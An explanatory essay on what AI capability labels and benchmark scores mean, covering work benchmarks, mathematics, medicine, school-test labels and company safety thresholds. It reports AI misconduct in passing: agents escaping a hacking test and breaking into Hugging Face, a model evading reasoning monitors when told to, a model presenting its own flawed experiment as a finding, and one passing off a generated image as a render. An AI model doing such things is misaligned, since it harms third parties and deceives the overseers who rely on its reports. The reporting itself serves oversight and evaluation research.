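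The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which passed the tests about two thirds of the time. Fable 5 scored 95.5%. Subtracting the same 24 points would give it an approval rate of about 71%, and halving its score would give 48%. There is no good reason to expect either rule to hold for a much newer model, so Fable 5's approval rate is unknown until maintainers review its patches.

### Two tests of paid work

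Two benchmarks use paid work outside software, and their scores are far apart. For the first, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals turn their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a quote for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim. Other experts in the same occupation then compare the AI's result with a professional's, without labels. On a subset of 220 tasks, the experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time, the best result of any model. (The paper also describes this as just over half, which looks like a slip.)

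The second, from *Remote Labor Index* by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. Reviewers compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as at least as good (Scale AI, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). Three reviewers vote on each project.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
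|---|---|---|
| Typical output | reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, design, audio |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score, October 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Best score, July 2026 | – | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

The February figures come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), and the July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on only 218 of the projects.

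Later results on GDPval mostly compare models with each other. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal successor to the test. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a rating of 1861 on another version, GDPval-AA v2. Neither figure shows how often a professional's work would have been better than the model's.

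Newer models do better on both benchmarks, so the models rank in largely the same order on each, but the gains differ in size. Between October and February, the best GDPval score rose by 26 points and the best Remote Labor Index score rose by less than two.

Brand and Burnham attribute the gap between the two to the longer projects and to the models' general weakness with images, sound and video. The second reason is plausible but untested, since nobody has given the same models matched projects that differ only in the kind of output. It fits the early failures, where reviewers often complained of childish drawings, missing files and buildings that changed shape from one view to the next. But models did succeed at some visual and audio work early on, including logos and sound effects.

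Having only one hour per project and little of the right software also held the models back in the first tests. The Center for AI Safety now gives them up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticises the work. Some of these improvements were already in place when Claude Opus 4.5 scored just under 4%, so they don't account for all of the later rise. But the models and their working conditions both changed in the July tests, and Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project while the others had $50. It is therefore uncertain how much of its lead comes from the model itself.

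### When does an unreliable worker save time?

A system that usually fails can still be worth using if checking its work is quick. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time for an expert who lets a model try a task, checks the result, and does the work herself if it isn't good enough:

$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

Here $M$ is the model's time, $R$ is the time for the check, $w$ is the share of results that are good enough, and $H$ is the time the expert would need alone. On the 220 tasks, $H$ averaged 404 minutes and $R$ averaged 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and had a $w$ of 39%, so

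$$T \approx 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}.$$

GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as the expert, but after checking and redoing, only 11% of the expert's time is saved.

The formula also gives a possible starting point for a band such as "useful under supervision". The model saves time if $w$ exceeds $(M+R)/H$, which is about 28% in this case. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down, and o4-mini, at 29.1%, would have roughly broken even. This cut score is based on time saved, but it applies only to work that takes about a quarter as long to check as to do.

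The same reasoning gives a less favourable result on the Remote Labor Index, where the average project cost the client $633. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects. If it spent its full $150 budget on each one, it would have to succeed on about 24% to pay for itself, even if checking were free.

These are calculations, not trial results, and they assume that the person checking notices every failure and that no failure is especially damaging. Other experts who reviewed the GPT-5 results that had lost to a professional's rated about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The developers in METR's first trial lost time overall, although they too were free to do the work themselves whenever the AI failed.

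### Epoch AI tries its own jobs

Epoch AI has also tested models on its staff's work, so readers can compare the results with its capabilities index. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards for employees. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these standards on average, which would make them "comparable to skilled humans" on the invented ladder. Yet Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

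A percentage score doesn't show what some of the failures were like. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about those models. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, it included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

Fable 5.1 did much better at making basic charts. Its first attempt was usually acceptable, so Epoch AI has partly automated that step in its daily work. Epoch AI also dropped the task from the test. This is sensible if the aim is to find out what remains to be automated, but the 65% therefore leaves out a clear success, and future scores could stay low even as models take over more of the work.

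In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the top two on Epoch's composite index. None met the standard for employees. The tasks come from a single small organisation, but the results show that a model can rank first on a composite index and still produce work that an employer would not accept as it stands.

### Mathematics: scores that held up

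In mathematics, high scores were followed by achievements that few people had expected so soon. Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in June 2026, and that the best models had reached 94% by September. Todd had predicted 32% by the end of the year, and he was more optimistic than most forecasters.

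AI has also solved an open problem, which would not be expected if these scores were due to leaked questions or some quirk of the test. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

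On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

An open problem is one of the best tests of real ability, because no model can have seen the answer in training and the solution can be checked without relying on the benchmark or the company that built the model. These proofs are strong evidence that high scores in mathematics reflected an ability to do mathematics.

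However, these results don't show how often models succeed. Companies announce the problems their models solve, but outsiders rarely learn how many others the models tried. A model that scores 94% on FrontierMath might solve one open problem in ten or one in a thousand. Alpöge also describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end, so the Riemann proof is evidence of what a specialist can do with a model. A less expert user might not have reached a proof.

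In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accept that AI can solve major mathematical problems, but regard this as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. If they are right, a label such as "exceeds mathematicians" would need evidence that people learn something from the proofs, though a label that covered only proving theorems would not.

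The evidence from cybersecurity is similar but weaker. The models that had solved nearly all of AISI's narrow tasks also broke into its simulated networks, so their scores predicted success on longer, more realistic tasks, though not on a real network.

### Medicine: good alone, no help to the public

AI systems often get impressive scores on medical exams. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025), a randomised study led by researchers at Oxford, tested whether patients benefit from the knowledge behind those scores. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain scenarios written by doctors, and asked them to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as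 a search engine.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People given a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The models were much better at naming conditions when they received the scenario directly, but most of that advantage disappeared when a member of the public had to describe the problem and interpret the reply.

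In the transcripts, users often left out important details, and the models' replies mixed good and bad suggestions that users couldn't tell apart, which may explain the result. This evidence is observational, since Bean and colleagues did not vary how much users typed or how many suggestions they received. They also tested two cheaper methods, medical exam questions and conversations with simulated patients, but neither predicted how real people would do.

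All three models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that they are.

### Why do some scores carry over?

Unlike videos and research plans, mathematical proofs can be checked by a computer. A model can therefore keep trying until its proof passes, and developers can train it on the results. In software, automatic tests cover only part of what people want. A METR experiment in which automatic tests and people judged the same patches showed that test scores can overstate how much people would accept.

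The broader claim that scores carry over best where answers are easy to check is still conjecture, because nobody has compared domains that differ only in this respect. It fits Epoch AI's results, in which models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. It also fits an experiment by the Center for AI Safety, which built an AI judge for freelance work and adjusted it to agree with human reviewers on older models. On newer models, the judge's estimates of the success rate were two to three times too high, although it still ranked the models almost correctly. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator instead of rendered from its crude 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the project in the right software and inspect it, which is the kind of work that AI agents are still bad at.

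Complete instructions also help. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their instructions to 42% of the original length, leaving out hints such as where to find data and how to format the result, GPT-5 did worse. They tried this with only one model, on an early version of the tasks. Missing instructions can't explain why scores on the Remote Labor Index are so much lower than on GDPval, because both supply everything the model needs. Ordinary office work rarely does, so both benchmarks probably overstate how well models would do at it.

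A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, mixes the relevant files with unrelated ones, as a real office might. The best score in February 2026 was 30%. The unrelated files may partly explain why it wasn't higher, but the designers had also refined the tasks to make them harder for models, and the two effects can't be separated.

The evidence on task length is contradictory. On GDPval, models do worse on tasks that take people longer, and METR's time horizons rely on the same pattern. On the Remote Labor Index, success stays level or even rises slightly with length. Models fail at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The best score on APEX-Agents was far below GDPval's, even though APEX-Agents tasks take experts only two hours on average. Length helps predict success within some kinds of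 work, such as coding, but does little to explain the differences between kinds. The tasks in all these comparisons also differ in many other ways, because no one has varied a task's length alone.

The effect of a human user has the best experimental support. The Oxford study and METR's first trial both measured people and models together, and both found worse results than the models' scores suggested. The Riemann proof shows that the combination can also work extremely well. One guess is that users benefit when they know enough to ask the right question and recognise a good answer, as Alpöge did and the Oxford participants often did not. This can't fully explain the difference, because METR's developers were experts on their own code and still lost time.

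## How are bands read, and what happens when decisions depend on them?

Few people who read a band label look up its definition, so most go by what the words usually mean. In American schools, this has caused the same misunderstanding for years.

### "Proficient" is not "at grade level"

The cut scores for "Proficient" on NAEP came from panels of judges, and the label means competency over challenging subject matter. That is not the same as being "on grade level", according to NAEP's own list of myths and facts, quoted by a teacher who wrote to the Press Herald. NAEP doesn't report how many pupils are at grade level.

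Many people think that "Proficient" on NAEP, the US national school assessment, means at grade level. Campbell Brown, a former television journalist, said in a video that two out of three American eighth graders could not read or do maths at grade level. When the education researcher Tom Loveless asked for her evidence, she cited NAEP. He replied in Brookings' *The NAEP proficiency myth* that "Proficient" is significantly above grade level. In 2023 Bari Weiss produced a podcast called "Why 65% of Fourth Graders Can't Really Read", and the columnist Nicholas Kristof wrote that two thirds of children struggle to read. Both figures, as Loveless points out, were the share of fourth graders who scored below "Proficient" in 2022, which may include pupils who read well for their age.

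Politicians in both parties make the mistake too, according to Lesley's *Open Letter to the National Assessment Governing Board*, which names Betsy DeVos, a former education secretary, and Tim Walberg, a committee chairman in Congress. Lesley thinks the Board should have dealt with the confusion long ago.

The Board has tried, but its staff have struggled with the word "proficient". Education Week (2016) reports that Cornelia Orr, then its executive director, told journalists in 2014 that proficient pupils "have had success with the challenging content on that grade level". Loveless objected that an ordinary listener would hear only "on grade level". The Education Week reporter had been using similar wording.

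This misreading makes pupils look worse than they are, because readers think most pupils have missed a lower standard than the real one. A label such as "exceeds humans" is more likely to make a machine look better than it is, since readers may assume it met a broader standard than the test applied.

### Do numbers beside the words help?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a similar problem with probabilities. It uses seven verbal terms, each defined numerically. For example, "very likely" means a probability of over 90%.

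The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probability the words conveyed. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. People read terms for both high and low probabilities as closer to 50% than the scientists intended, and this pattern was much the same across the study's 24 countries and 17 languages.

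The researchers then printed the numerical range next to each term. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, which puts the number of participants at 10,000, this raised the share of readings that matched the panel's definitions from 27% to 40%. For the most extreme terms, the share doubled. That is a large gain from a small change, but three in five readings still fell outside the range printed next to the term.

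In an earlier American experiment, people's readings also varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. AI enthusiasts and sceptics might likewise read "comparable to skilled humans" very differently, but this is a guess, since these experiments tested only words for probabilities.

Whether a term is positive or negative may also affect how people read it. The panel recommends calling an improbable outcome "unlikely" rather than saying it has "a small probability". Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* that negative terms like "unlikely" get in the way of the message.

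Budescu (2016) advised the panel to let authors print a narrower range than the default when their data justify it. If "likely" normally means 60–85%, authors could write "likely (65–75%)". An AI evaluator could similarly print "comparable to skilled humans (75–81)" for a system that scored 78 with a standard error of 3. But this range would help less than a range of probabilities, because a composite score means little to most readers.

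### Experts who still have jobs

When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab announced that AI models had surpassed domain experts, a reader objected that this clearly wasn't true, because experts are still employable. The reader thought the group names obscured a more modest finding, that AI can do increasingly complex tasks.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab pointed to its narrow definition of the label, which covers only closed-ended test tasks. It had already written that a model at "Domain Expert level" can't necessarily replace experts at work. But it conceded that the summary at the top of the article had perhaps stated this restriction "too succinctly".

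The objection is a weak argument about test scores, because a job contains much that no exam covers. It is more useful as evidence of how people read labels, since this reader had the full article, including the caveat, and still thought the label claimed too much.

### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI companies also use bands to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Their safety frameworks define capability thresholds. Each threshold has a descriptor and a consequence, but most have no cut score.

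OpenAI has two such bands, High and Critical. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to use.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, describes four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations that rely on them, and one concerns automated research. The table summarises three thresholds from the two companies.

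| Threshold | A model meets it if | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | applies safeguards during development as well as before release |
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | it significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain weapons and use them, with potentially catastrophic damage | keeps filters on dangerous requests, access controls and security measures at least as strong as its existing ones |
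| Anthropic: automated research | it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or AI automation dramatically accelerates AI progress | completes ambitious security projects, logs and analyses all critical AI development, and publishes risk reports with outside review |

Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong case that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't promise to meet that standard alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This is a reasonable concern, but without that promise, crossing one of Anthropic's thresholds commits the company to less than a reader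 of the recommendations might assume.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework include one for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. They also provide for early-warning tests with a lower "alert threshold". A model that crosses it may reach a critical level before the next round of testing, so evaluators can respond before they are sure.

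None of these descriptors is easy to test. Anthropic counts AI progress as dramatically accelerated if it runs at twice the rate it would have had without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI made much difference. The policy gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power and the efficiency of algorithms both triple, which together make a ninefold gain. Two years of progress in one would be

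$$9 \times 9 = 81,$$

an 81-fold gain, and not the 18-fold gain that "double" might suggest. Someone then has to judge how fast progress would have been without AI and whether automation plausibly explains the difference. Anthropic says openly that it can't yet specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### How Astra became "Critical"

OpenAI faced such a decision with its model Astra. In July 2026, before OpenAI had assessed Astra, agents that OpenAI was running through a test of hacking skills escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. At the time, OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another person quoted by Fortune thought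 the threshold might require a more severe flaw, one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

The wording allows both views. One escape and one victim don't show that a model can break into "many" critical systems. They might meet the other condition, a new kind of attack on a hardened target, depending on what counts as new and hardened.

OpenAI treated Astra, which had no part in the incident, differently. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Because of this uncertainty, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra wherever that work didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and monitored everything its agents did.

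OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, and *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only that summer. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack on the browser that took over the computer when someone opened a web page, and it combined several flaws in the operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

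The perfect score on ExploitBench could not establish whether Astra met the threshold, because the benchmark uses known flaws and the threshold is about unknown ones. The expert assessments are much closer to the descriptor, but they cover only one browser and one operating system in any detail, so OpenAI had to judge that Astra could do the same to "many" systems. That judgement seems reasonable, and it led to a stricter rating than a literal reading of the evidence would have required.

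Two days later OpenAI released Astra to the public. The framework permits the release of a "Critical" model if the safeguards are good enough, so the label doesn't mean "too dangerous to release." OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help in its tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, the company gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade the systems that monitor its reasoning, and that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI points out that Astra broke security rules less often when nobody told it to.

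### When tests no longer settle the matter

Astra could be tested on a task that resembled the threshold. Anthropic had a harder case in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached AI R&D-4, its policy's threshold at the time for a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research. It decided that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but Anthropic (2026) also wrote that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

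Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not that model crossed the threshold, so it published one for Opus 4.6. Writing a report takes little effort compared with the harm it might prevent, so it was sensible to do this without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

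Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The current threshold for automated research requires a model that could replace the company's entire research staff, or a dramatic acceleration of progress, which is much harder to reach than automating entry-level work. Sabotage now has a separate threshold, which depends partly on how much people rely on the AI and what it has access to. The new policy may well track the risks better. It also removed a threshold that Anthropic was finding it hard to be confident its models were below, and Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

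*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the self-improvement threshold in OpenAI's framework for referring to a "superhuman research-scientist" without giving a criterion for one. It adds that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. OpenAI also has a strong commercial interest in whether its models are judged to have crossed the threshold.

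### The "research intern"

OpenAI has also used labels to set public goals. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026), which also attributed the result to the company's own metrics, reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. This ratio measures how heavily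 researchers use the agents rather than how good the results are, since a failed attempt presumably takes agent time too.

Figures that OpenAI published the following month give a better idea of what the intern can do alone.

| Human time a research task would need | Agents' success, March 2026 | Agents' success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If "can carry out" meant succeeding at least half the time without help, the agents would have missed the standard even on tasks of a few hours. But OpenAI's definition includes human direction, which these figures leave out, and it doesn't specify how often an agent must succeed. The claim may therefore be true, and outsiders cannot disprove it.

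When asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, OpenAI's researchers gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Few teams would give up that much for a human intern. But many readers will picture an intern as a promising student who needs less help each week, and agents that fail at most half-day tasks when left alone are not much like that.

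### When a contract depends on "AGI"

Labels can also have financial consequences. For years, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board had the right to decide when the company had achieved it. Microsoft could therefore have lost access if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. It would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, regardless of the panel's decision.

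The panel addressed an obvious conflict of interest, because OpenAI would gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. It did not provide a definition, and under the wording of OpenAI's charter it must still decide which work counts as economically valuable, how to weigh that work and which people to use for comparison. The fixed dates are probably the more practical safeguard, because nobody can dispute whether a date such as 2032 has arrived.

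### Why one cut score can't suit everyone

Placing a system in too high a band harms different people from placing it in too low a band. If OpenAI was wrong to rate Astra as Critical, the mistake mostly harmed the company and its customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A large training run stayed on hold until 28 August, although some of that delay was a response to the Hugging Face incident and would have happened anyway. OpenAI also warned users that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems. If it had rated Astra too low, the victims could have been organisations that had never used its products, as Hugging Face's experience suggests.

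When labels describe ability instead of danger, a hospital that buys an overrated system exposes its patients to bad advice, and a developer whose system is underrated loses sales.

The best point at which to act depends on how these costs compare. Let $p$ be the probability that a system is above the line, $A$ the cost of acting when it is below, and $B$ the cost of failing to act when it is above. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)A$ and not acting has one of $pB$, so it is better to act when

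$$p > \frac{A}{A+B}.$$

The top band of the invented ladder starts at 80, and the test in this example has a standard error of 3. A regulator wants extra safeguards for systems in that band, and thinks missing such a system would be 20 times as bad as imposing safeguards unnecessarily. She should act once $p$ exceeds 1/21, or about 5%, which happens at a score of 75 if she has no other information about the system. An employer wants to let a system work unsupervised if it belongs in the band, and thinks trusting one that doesn't belong there would be nine times as bad as failing to use one that does. He should wait until $p$ exceeds 90%, at a score of about 84.

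The regulator is therefore right to consider a system that scores 78 strong enough to worry about, and the employer is right to consider it too weak to trust. Neither can get the answer they need from the published label, "comparable to skilled humans".

A very low bar for action can make warnings less useful. If evaluators can't rule out danger for any new model, every model gets the same warning, which no longer helps anyone choose between them. OpenAI reduced this problem with Astra by acting in two steps. It tightened security inside the company on suspicion alone, but waited for more evidence before deciding on the formal rating.

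## Why are bands hard to validate, and what would make them easier to check?

Anyone who acts on a band label relies on a series of inferences that starts with test answers. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Michael Kane recommends writing down these inferences and the assumptions behind them, then asking whether the argument is complete and the assumptions are plausible.

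Suppose a system scores 84 on the invented ladder, and its developer says it "reliably exceeds humans". The argument for that claim has four steps. The evidence in the last column adapts the examples in *Validation of educational assessments* to AI.

| Step | What the developer assumes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| From performance to score | 84 reflects how good the answers were | correct answer keys, graders who agree with one another |
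| From score to similar tasks | the system would beat people again on new tasks of the same kind | a large, representative sample of unseen tasks, which people also attempted |
| From similar tasks to real work | the system does better than people at the job | a comparison on actual work under normal conditions |
| From real work to a decision | acting on the label has good results | a record of costs, errors and harm where people acted on it |

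Strong evidence for one step doesn't make up for weak evidence for another. If each of the four steps independently had an 80% chance of being sound, the whole argument would have a 41% chance. Even if the steps weren't independent, the argument could be no more likely to be sound than its weakest step.

### From test answers to a decision

A benchmark score can misrepresent a system's performance because a correct answer can lose points for being in the wrong form. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared its results with those of HELM, an earlier large study. On four benchmarks that required a free-text answer to match a label exactly, the two studies' results correlated at only 0.25, compared with 0.74 on the other ten. The likely cause was formatting, since HELM had first shown the models some worked examples. Only three models were in both studies, so the correlations are rough.

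*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that are together sufficient for generalising from a test score to similar tasks: the system is independent of the test data, the questions are a random sample of those tasks, and there are enough questions. The paper discusses ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. When other researchers rebuilt it with new pictures by the same procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse. With a drop of that size, the system that scored 84 would lose its top label.

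Generalizing from test results to real work is harder because the task itself changes. Reynolds imagines a model that answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it is given the relevant text, and a separate study in which lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a tool that has to search for the law itself. If the tool overlooks a decisive case in 20% of its searches, a fifth of the reviewed memos are seriously defective even though both studies are correct. Neither study would reveal this, because the benchmark doesn't test searching and the lawyers check only for invented citations.

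Combining two studies can mislead even when they cover the same systems and tasks. Reynolds points out that high-scoring systems may make errors that reviewers are less likely to notice. Suppose a high scorer makes 10 errors in 100 drafts, mostly omissions, and reviewers catch 5. A low scorer makes 20 errors, mostly invented citations, and reviewers catch 19. Reviewers catch 80% of all the errors, and applying that rate to each system suggests that 2 errors remain in the high scorer's drafts and 4 in the low scorer's. The actual numbers are 5 and 1, so the low scorer's drafts have fewer errors after review.

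Freiesleben and Zezulka also ask whether a rule for acting on a score reflects what people value, treats different groups fairly and avoids harmful effects on the wider system. These wider effects matter more for AI than for a human professional. If a thousand firms replace their own reviewers with the same AI system, they all share its blind spot, even if it makes fewer errors than any of the reviewers did.

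### How much evidence do benchmarks provide?

Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, narrowed the set using keywords and an AI model, and had 29 experts choose and read the final papers.

| What the paper did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what it wanted to measure | 78.2% |
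| Gave evidence or an argument that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared results with another benchmark of something similar | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Most of the benchmarks therefore lacked even the basics needed to support a claim about humans. The 53.4% is also generous, because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' needs better. Of the definitions, 47.8% covered concepts that people define differently, such as "harmlessness".

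The choice of questions was another weakness. About 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on easily available data, while 17.1% used at least some random sampling. Convenient questions can differ from the rest in ways that affect scores. For example, AIME, a mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle. A model's score on them is a poor predictor of how well it handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

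The review has limits. Two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it ends in 2024, before GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. The benchmarks behind a band today may therefore be closer to real work than the average benchmark in the review.

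### What would real competence look like?

Checking whether test scores predict performance in real work requires a criterion measure, which is a separate measure of how well people or systems do that work. For college admissions tests, students' first-year grades serve as a rough one. For a label like "reliably exceeds humans", there are many possible measures and no agreement on which to use. A lawyer's work, for example, could be measured by client satisfaction, other lawyers' ratings or the number of cases won, and each measure might favour a different lawyer.

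Even employment figures, which look more objective, are hard to interpret as evidence of AI capability, as Gan (2026) explains in *Execution and Evaluation*. Employers would presumably hire fewer people for a job if AI exceeded humans at it, but employment also depends on how much work there is, how many people want the job and how its tasks change. If AI doubles each translator's output and demand for translations doubles too, employment stays the same however good the AI is. In every period Gan examined since 2012, employment has also grown more slowly in white-collar jobs that consist mostly of producing things than in those that consist mostly of checking them. Someone who compares employment only from 2022 onward could mistake this older trend for an effect of AI.

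Expert opinion is the usual alternative, but experts disagree. Gan used AI to score how much of each task is producing rather than judging, and asked four people to rate 200 of the tasks. Their ratings varied so much that he concluded no task has a single correct value. The average of their ratings was still useful, and the AI's scores correlated with it at 0.81. Although these people rated kinds of tasks rather than the quality of work, an evaluator who relies on experts would probably also need several for each piece of work.

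Outcomes also depend on who uses a system, which tools it has, what it costs and whether anyone adopts it. The Oxford study of medical advice found that the public got little benefit from using models that did well alone. A good test may also predict outcomes poorly because some outcomes are hard to predict from any data. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a challenge in which researchers submitted 160 models to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds, using surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best results were 0.23 for hardship at home and 0.19 for school grades. An evaluator who finds that band labels predict outcomes poorly should check how well other measures predict the same outcomes before concluding that the labels are at fault.

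### Models change before the results are in

Some of the most important outcomes take years to appear. A badly drafted contract may cause no trouble until a dispute three years later, and by then the developer has replaced the system that wrote it. Reynolds notes that a result for one version doesn't carry over to the next just because the product has kept its name. Evaluators can measure outcomes that appear sooner, such as whether an expert likes the draft, but these are less closely related to what the client cares about.

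They could instead try to validate the test. If scores on the same test had predicted outcomes for ten generations of models, we could reasonably trust them for the eleventh. But the test would have to stay the same without becoming too easy, and developers would have years to train models towards it.

Researchers can end up fitting their methods to a test without cheating. *Measuring what Matters* explains that when many researchers try to improve on a popular benchmark, the methods that suit it survive. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind. Leaked questions probably explain part of that drop.

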